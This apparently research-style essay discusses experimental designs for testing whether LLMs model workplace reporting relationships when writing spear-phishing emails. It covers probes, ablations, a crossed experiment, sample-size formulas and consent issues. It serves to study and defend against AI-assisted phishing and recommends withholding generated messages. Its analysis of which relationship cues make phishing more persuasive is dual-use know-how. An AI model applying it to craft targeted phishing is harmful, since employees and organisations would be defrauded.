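The researchers would give the model two descriptions of the company that differ only in whether Tomasz manages Ines or she manages him. The model's answers about approvals should swap, and its answers about unrelated matters, such as which supplier sells pipes, should stay the same.

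If the model correctly states who manages whom in each version but says that Tomasz approves Ines's holiday in both, it is repeating the relationship without using it to predict. If all the relevant answers swap between versions, it is using the relationship. The researchers should count a pair of questions as correct only when the model gets both versions right, because a model that always picks the person with the grander title would get half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

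Much of a model's apparent social skill could come from job titles alone. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that when models play people of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher, most adapt their language to the other person roughly as people do, though the difference between the two ranks' adaptation is smaller. The models could be responding to the relationship between the two characters or drawing on how principals and teachers usually talk. Testing them on a school where the teacher has authority over the principal would help to separate these explanations.

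One test is to remove the stated relationship but leave the evidence for it. The model would receive one of three versions. The first states that Ines reports to Tomasz. The second omits this but keeps the conference programme and the press release. The third omits those as well.

A model that can only repeat what it is given would succeed only in the first version, while one that can infer would also succeed in the second. The third version is the control. If the model names Tomasz as often there as in the second, it is relying on something else, perhaps his title, and its success in the second doesn't count as inference. If it names the right manager 70% of the time with the evidence and 25% without it, the evidence accounts for 45 percentage points and the rest could be guesswork. It would also be useful to record how often the model answers that the manager can't be determined, since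 a model that always names somebody would give an attacker many wrong names.

A right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. To look inside the model, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the model's internal activity while it processes a text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment of this kind on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could separately read what a character in a story believed and what was true. The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity along the directions the probes had found. This changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the researchers hadn't used to train the probes.

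A similar probe could look for a representation of "Tomasz manages Ines". Finding one would show only that the information is present. A stronger test is to alter the representation and check the model's answers. If the model then treats Ines as the manager in questions about approvals, while its other answers stay the same, it uses the representation to answer those questions. If nothing changes, the model may not use the representation, or the probe may have found the wrong thing.

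This test needs access to the model's internals, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders for their main models. But the German university's experiment used open LLMs, so other researchers could examine the same models.

All three tests share a weakness if they rely on questions. A model may answer questions about a company well but ignore the answers when it writes, or answer badly but still take the relationships into account when it writes. Slater and colleagues found 74 false-belief tasks in which GPT-5 achieved the goal by acting but got at least one of the matching questions wrong, and 62 in which the opposite happened. To connect the tests with emails, researchers would also have to check whether changing a relationship changes what the model writes, for instance in a harmless request for comments on a report.

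### Whether good prediction is understanding

Someone might object that an LLM understands Ines's working relationships if it can predict who could ask her for what and how she would react, because there is nothing more to understanding them. De Haan and colleagues take a similar position for their study. They follow Alan Turing in treating a system that acts as if it has a skill as having it, and leave aside what else might be going on in the model.

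Moore and colleagues disagree. In the standard false-belief test, a child has to predict where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. They point out that the child can get this right without attributing any belief to Sally, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

However, a shortcut should fail in some cases, as the rule about marbles does if a friend has told Sally about the move. If an LLM's predictions stayed correct when reporting lines were reversed, statements were missing and companies were unfamiliar, it would be hard to say what the LLM lacked. De Haan and colleagues accept that failure on altered versions of a problem can show that a skill isn't real. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems, since both can accept that o3's failure against the bot revealed a limit, and neither should be impressed by correct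 answers to familiar questions.

The relationship view of phishing doesn't need the more demanding standard. It makes no difference to Ines whether the LLM models her working relationships through a causal theory of her mind or through associations about managers and clerks, as long as its judgements change correctly when the facts do.

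## How ablation experiments could separate the explanations

An ablation removes or alters one ingredient while holding the rest fixed, to measure how much of the effect depends on it. The simplest way to ablate relationships from AI-written spear-phishing would be to delete them from the target profile given to the LLM. Researchers would send some payments clerks emails based on profiles that identify their managers, send others emails based on profiles that don't, and compare the click rates.

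This is a poor test by itself, because the LLM writes a whole new email each time. The topic, sender, length and tone can all change when the relationship is left out, as in the survey by Francia and colleagues, and any of these changes could affect whether people click.

### Comparable readers, different emails

Randomly assigning emails makes the groups of readers comparable, but not the emails themselves. Fong and Grimmer (2023) illustrate this problem in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, using made-up figures for political ads. In their example, negativity lowers turnout by 8 percentage points. Discussing policy raises turnout, and negative ads are less likely to do it. Even with random assignment, a simple comparison therefore shows a drop of 10.7 points, because it includes the effect of less policy discussion as well as the effect of negativity.

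The flaw is common. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles in two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments. Of these, 29 were survey experiments. In about two thirds of the 29, the effect attributed to the feature of interest could have come from another feature of the text, and 97% used only one text per condition.

Having an LLM write the texts doesn't solve this. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had an LLM write biographies of politicians, some with a military background. They warn that asking for one feature can bring in others, because LLMs learn which words go together in real texts. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, intervened more directly by strengthening one concept at a time inside the model while it wrote, but they still call such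 steering "rarely 'surgical'".

Deleting relationships from the profile helps answer practical questions, such as whether a water company should take its staff list offline. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes the natural effect of a feature, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it, from its isolated effect, which excludes them. The company needs to know something close to the natural effect, meaning everything an LLM would do differently if it knew who works with whom. To determine why the emails work, researchers need the isolated effect.

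### Editing a finished message

A better ablation starts from a finished message and changes one thing. The researchers fix the topic, request, length and sender's address, and leave a blank for the colleague's name. To vary the pressure, they keep the facts and change only the deadline or the reward. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, recommend a similar division for course descriptions. A teacher can't turn a statistics course into a chemistry course to attract students, so they hold the content fixed and look for style changes that raise enrolment.

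The researchers need to test more than one message, because the effect of an edit may depend on the message. A colleague's name might help in an email about invoices but look odd in one about parking. Fong and Grimmer recommend many texts per condition for this reason. Here, the researchers might write 40 basic messages and produce every version of each.

Some unwanted differences will remain. A deadline, for example, adds words and may make the message sound colder. Readers who don't know how participants responded can rate each version for tone and clarity, and researchers can adjust for those ratings. But Fong and Grimmer warn against adjusting for a feature that the treatment causes. If mentioning Tomasz makes an email sound friendlier, and the friendliness persuades Ines, adjusting for friendliness would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

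Adjusting for too much also causes problems. Researchers can have a model turn each email into a long list of numbers that describes nearly everything about it. Feldman and colleagues point out that these numbers also encode whether the email contains the feature under study, so no email with the feature has a comparable one without it. They remove that information before adjusting, which reduced errors in their simulations. When the feature is a colleague's name, editing the text well in the first place is simpler and safer.

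Researchers should also decide what counts as a relationship before they see the results. Otherwise they could read the successful emails, notice that many mention a shared project, and define "relationship" to include projects. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) recommends developing the coding rules on one part of the data and estimating effects on another. This leaves fewer responses for the main analysis but stops researchers from fitting their categories to chance patterns.

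### Twelve versions

Francia and colleagues call for a fully crossed experiment that controls the sender's identity and the level of personalization independently. To separate all three views, the experiment needs three factors:

- **Relationship:** the message mentions a true colleague, an invented but plausible colleague, or no colleague.
- **Contextual fit:** the topic and request suit the reader's job well or badly.
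- **Persuasion cues:** the message includes pressure or a reward, or it doesn't.

Crossing them gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of each message, and chance decides which version a reader gets.

Changing one factor can easily change another. Tomasz is Ines's manager, so using his name also adds authority. The invented colleague therefore needs the same rank, and the persuasion cues should not depend on a person; a deadline would work. To vary fit without changing the texts, the researchers can send messages about invoices and messages about laboratory samples to both payments clerks and chemists. Each topic then fits only one group, so the researchers won't mistake a topic's general appeal for better fit.

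The table gives the predictions of each view in its simple form. The last two rows need extra controls.

| Comparison | Relationship modelling | Generic persuasion | Contextual fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or invented colleague | True clearly better | About equal | About equal |
| Invented colleague or none | About equal | Invented somewhat better | About equal |
| High or low fit | High better, mainly with a true colleague | About equal | High clearly better |
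| Cues or no cues | Small difference | Cues clearly better | Small difference |
| Request that suits the named colleague or one that doesn't | Suitable request clearly better | About equal | About equal, if both suit the reader's job |
| Message written for this reader or for someone else in the same job | Own message better | About equal | About equal |

Real results would probably be mixed, and some combinations would be more informative than a win for one view.

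| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True and invented colleagues help equally | The mention of a colleague works as a generic cue |
| A true colleague helps only when the topic fits | Readers consider the person and the request together |
| Cues help only when the topic doesn't fit | Pressure makes up for a weak pretext |
| An invented colleague does better than a true one | Readers notice when a message is out of character for someone they know |
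| All versions do equally well | Fluent text is enough, or the experiment is too small |

Suppose the experiment gave these invented click rates, as shares of emails delivered, averaged over messages with and without cues:

| | High fit | Low fit |
|---|---|---|
| True colleague | 13% | 7% |
| Invented colleague | 10% | 7% |
| No colleague | 9% | 6% |

Fit would then matter most, since it raises the click rate by three to six points in every row. Mentioning any colleague adds one point, and a real colleague adds another three only if the topic fits. Someone who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would find a seven-point gap and might attribute all of it to the relationship.

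### Real and invented colleagues

Comparing a message that names a real colleague with one that names an invented colleague tests whether the relationship itself matters or only the appearance of one. Both versions contain a name, a role and the same request. If Ines responds equally to both, her relationship with Tomasz isn't the reason she responds.

The names have to be comparable, because people may respond differently to a woman's name than to a man's, or to a common name than to a rare one. One solution is to use each name in both conditions. The name of Ines's real colleague is also given to an invented colleague of somebody at another company, and vice versa.

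An invented name can match a real coworker's by chance. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, one email written without any information about coworkers used the first name of the participant's coworker. Researchers running an ablation experiment should therefore ask each participant beforehand for a list of first names to avoid.

Readers may also believe they know a colleague who doesn't exist, especially at a large company. Imai and Nakamura distinguish the features a text contains from the features readers perceive in it, and use the first to estimate the effect of the second. Suppose 90% of readers believe they know the real colleague, 30% believe they know the invented one, and using the real name raises click intention by 6 percentage points. Changing the name changed the belief for 60% of readers, so the belief raises their click intention by about 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. This calculation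 assumes that the name affects click intention only through the belief, which would be false if, say, the real name also reminded people of an unfinished task.

If messages using real colleagues' names do better, it would still be unclear what the attacker needed to know, because a contact list alone could have supplied Tomasz's name.

### The same names with the requests swapped

The researchers can test whether roles matter as well as names by keeping the names and swapping the requests. Suppose Ines works with Tomasz, who approves her payments, and Rosa, who looks after the system that stores the supplier records. One request is about the order in which to pay invoices, which is Tomasz's responsibility, and the other is about records that failed to transfer, which is Rosa's. Both requests are ordinary parts of Ines's job.

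Two of the four versions attach each request to the right person, and the other two swap the requests, so every name and every request appears equally often in both groups. If the versions with the right pairings work better, Ines must be considering whether this person would make this request. If all four work equally well, a familiar name and a familiar task are enough, and an attacker gains little from knowing who is responsible for what.

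The researchers would have to check with participants that the swapped requests are unsuitable. In a small office Tomasz might also handle the records, and in many companies a manager can plausibly ask about almost anything. A weak result could then mean that the versions hardly differed.

### Messages written for someone else

In the third control, people read messages that an LLM wrote for somebody else in the same job. Suppose Maren, like Ines, is a payments clerk at the water company, but works in another office and has a different manager. The LLM writes one message for each woman. Each then rates both messages, with her own name in the greeting.

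Suppose Ines rates the message written for her 70 out of 100 and the one written for Maren 60, while Maren rates both 50. The 10-point gap in Ines's ratings may overstate the benefit of tailoring, because her message might be better written, which would raise both women's ratings of it. Averaging over both women removes this advantage. Their own messages average 60 and the exchanged ones 55, so the benefit of tailoring is 5 points.

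The same texts appear on both sides of the comparison, so the LLM can choose the topic, tone and sender freely. This makes the exchange the best of the three controls for studying what an LLM writes. It can also test the reader's side and the model's side together. The researchers would give the LLM the same job description for both women and vary only the information about their colleagues. If each woman then preferred the message written for her, the LLM must have used that information in a way that mattered to her. If the information didn't say who her manager was, and her preference depended on who the manager was, the LLM must also have inferred that relationship.

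If the profiles also contained projects and hobbies, people might prefer their own messages because of those details instead. Two clerks at the same company may also know each other's managers, which would make the exchanged messages more convincing than a stranger's.

### How many people a field test needs

Suppose 13% of people click when the message mentions a true colleague and 10% when it mentions an invented one, as shares of emails delivered. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

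n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting the difference if it exists. So

n = 7.85 × (0.1131 + 0.0900) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

The experiment needs about 1,770 people in each group, or 3,540 in all, counting only those whose emails arrive. If one in ten emails failed to arrive, as happened at the German university, the researchers would have to send nearly 2,000 per group.

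To compare mentioning a true colleague with mentioning an invented one, the crossed design would need about 443 people for each of its 12 versions, or some 5,300 in all. Four versions mention each kind of colleague, so pooling them would give the 1,770 people needed on each side of the comparison. The same sample would also provide estimates of the average effects of fit and of cues.

Testing whether a true colleague helps *more* when the topic fits requires many more people. This is an interaction, a difference between two differences. In a two-by-two design, the simplest version, the researchers subtract the effect of a true colleague at low fit from the effect at high fit. The result contains the random variation of four groups instead of two, so detecting a three-point interaction takes twice as many people per group as detecting a three-point difference between two groups. That is about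 3,540 people in each of four groups, or about 14,000 in total.

This assumes that responses vary about as much in all four groups as in the first example. With the invented figures in the table above, where both click rates at low fit are 7%, the number falls to about 2,900 per group, which is still over 11,000 people in total. The German university had only 4,010 employees with public information about them, so several organizations would have to run the same experiment together.

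The test with swapped requests needs fewer people, even though it also has four groups, because the researchers can compare the two suitable versions with the two unsuitable ones. If suitable requests get three points more than unsuitable ones, this comparison takes 3,540 people in total. It is therefore feasible to test whether roles matter, but testing whether they matter more in some emails than in others takes many more people.

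### Several ratings from each person

Surveys need fewer people because each person can rate several messages. Some people trust nearly every message and others almost none, which adds a lot of random variation when different people see different versions. Comparing two ratings from the same person removes much of that variation. If ρ is the correlation between a person's responses to the two versions, the number of people needed is roughly n(1 − ρ), where n is the size of one group in the formula above. With a correlation of 0.5, about 890 people could replace 3,540 split between two groups.

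Francia and colleagues tested four levels of information with 180 participants. Their published averages and confidence intervals suggest that an experiment with one rating per person would have needed roughly 550 people per level, or 2,200 in all, to compare the highest and lowest levels as precisely.

The drawback of showing each person several versions is that they can work out what the researchers are varying. After two messages that differ only in a name, Ines would start to pay attention to names, which she might not do with a single email on a busy morning. This would probably exaggerate the difference in effect between naming a real colleague and naming an invented one. Early messages can also change how people judge later ones, and people get tired.

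Random order spreads these effects evenly across the versions but doesn't remove them. Analysing only the first message each person saw is a useful check. That comparison is less precise, but nobody has had a chance to spot the pattern. Participants should also never see two versions of the same basic message.

Having each person rate several emails can't replace a field test, because a survey measures whether people intend to click, not whether they do. A field test can't easily use the same repeated design, because an employee who had received one training email with a link to a warning page would read the next email differently.

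Researchers could sensibly run all 12 versions in a survey first, then test only one or two comparisons in the field. The survey could rule out ideas that make no difference even to people reading closely. But it could miss effects that depend on careless reading, which is a particular problem for persuasion cues.

### Reports and phone calls

An experiment that counted only clicks would miss some of the ways a real relationship could affect the reader. Tomasz's name might make Ines more likely to click, but it also gives her somebody to ring to check the message, which could expose the attack.

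Francia and colleagues let participants choose only one action, but in practice people can take several, and the order matters. Ines might click and then report the email five minutes later, or ring Tomasz first and never click. A better survey would let people choose a sequence of actions and include ignoring the email as an option.

Researchers should also ask participants how they would check the request. A reply reaches only the attacker, while calling a known number or walking to Tomasz's desk would usually expose the fraud. On the relationship view, a request that doesn't suit Tomasz should lead more people to check with him in person than one that does. If the name is only decoration, the kind of request should not affect how many people ask him.

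Researchers should measure reporting separately because one report can protect everybody. If each of 20 recipients independently has a 5% chance of reporting an email, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If each has a 3% chance, it falls to 46%. A version that gets no extra clicks but fewer reports could therefore still help an attacker. In a field test, researchers can count reports easily, but to count phone calls they would have to tell Tomasz about the experiment and ask him to keep a record.

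### Consent, and people who never agreed to take part

A disclosed survey is the easiest of these experiments to justify. Francia and colleagues chose one because a field experiment would have meant sending deceptive messages about real coworkers and projects into real workplaces. Participants consented and could withdraw.

The participants' coworkers had no such choice. Francia and colleagues treated coworkers' names as third-party personal information, asked for first names only, and told participants not to enter anything confidential. The names still went to OpenAI's servers, where they could remain in logs for up to 30 days. Francia and colleagues also documented no screening of the emails before participants saw them.

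Editing finished messages would avoid both problems. The survey page could insert the name on the participant's own computer, so researchers wouldn't have to send it to an LLM. They could also read every message in advance. The test with exchanged messages still requires an LLM to write about real people, so researchers should run it on a model they control.

A fictional workplace needs no real names, but reading that Tomasz is your manager is very different from having worked for him. Researchers could make these relationships more real by having volunteers work together for a few weeks in an invented company, with actual managers and shared tasks. Everyone named in a message would have agreed to be named. The experiment would be small and expensive, but it could record real clicks and attempts to check whether a message was genuine.

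Large field tests would probably have to be part of an approved training programme, as in Czybik and colleagues' *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. The university's administration, security officer and elected staff council reviewed or approved the training there, and data protection officers approved the research. The researchers read every email before sending it, removed four, and explained the exercise to everyone afterwards.

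Employees couldn't opt out, and the researchers didn't ask for their consent. Czybik and colleagues argue that the study added little risk, since the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. That argument is reasonable for invented senders at outside organizations but much less convincing for messages that use a real manager's name. Ordinary training wouldn't necessarily do that, and Ines might trust Tomasz less afterwards. At a minimum, the researchers should get Tomasz's agreement first, mention him instead of writing as him, and promptly explain the exercise to both of them.

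Anonymity also prevented the researchers from removing a person's data later. The staff council required that nobody could link a click to an employee, to protect people from punishment. Czybik and colleagues call their design one possible compromise, not a general template. An ablation could keep the same protection by recording only which version each anonymous click came from. To follow one person from a click to a report, the system would have to join the two events under a random code and never store the name.

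The results could also help attackers. Czybik and colleagues withheld their program because it turns an email address into a personalized phishing email. They offer it only to security institutions and researchers after an ethical review. Francia and colleagues withheld participants' data and the original messages. Researchers who run a crossed experiment should also withhold the finished messages, anything that would let someone generate more of them, and any ranking of individual messages by success.

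Other researchers can check the conclusions without that material if they have the design, the coding rules, the number of people and responses for each version, and the analysis code. Reviewers who have to confirm that two versions differ only in a name could read the messages under a confidentiality agreement.
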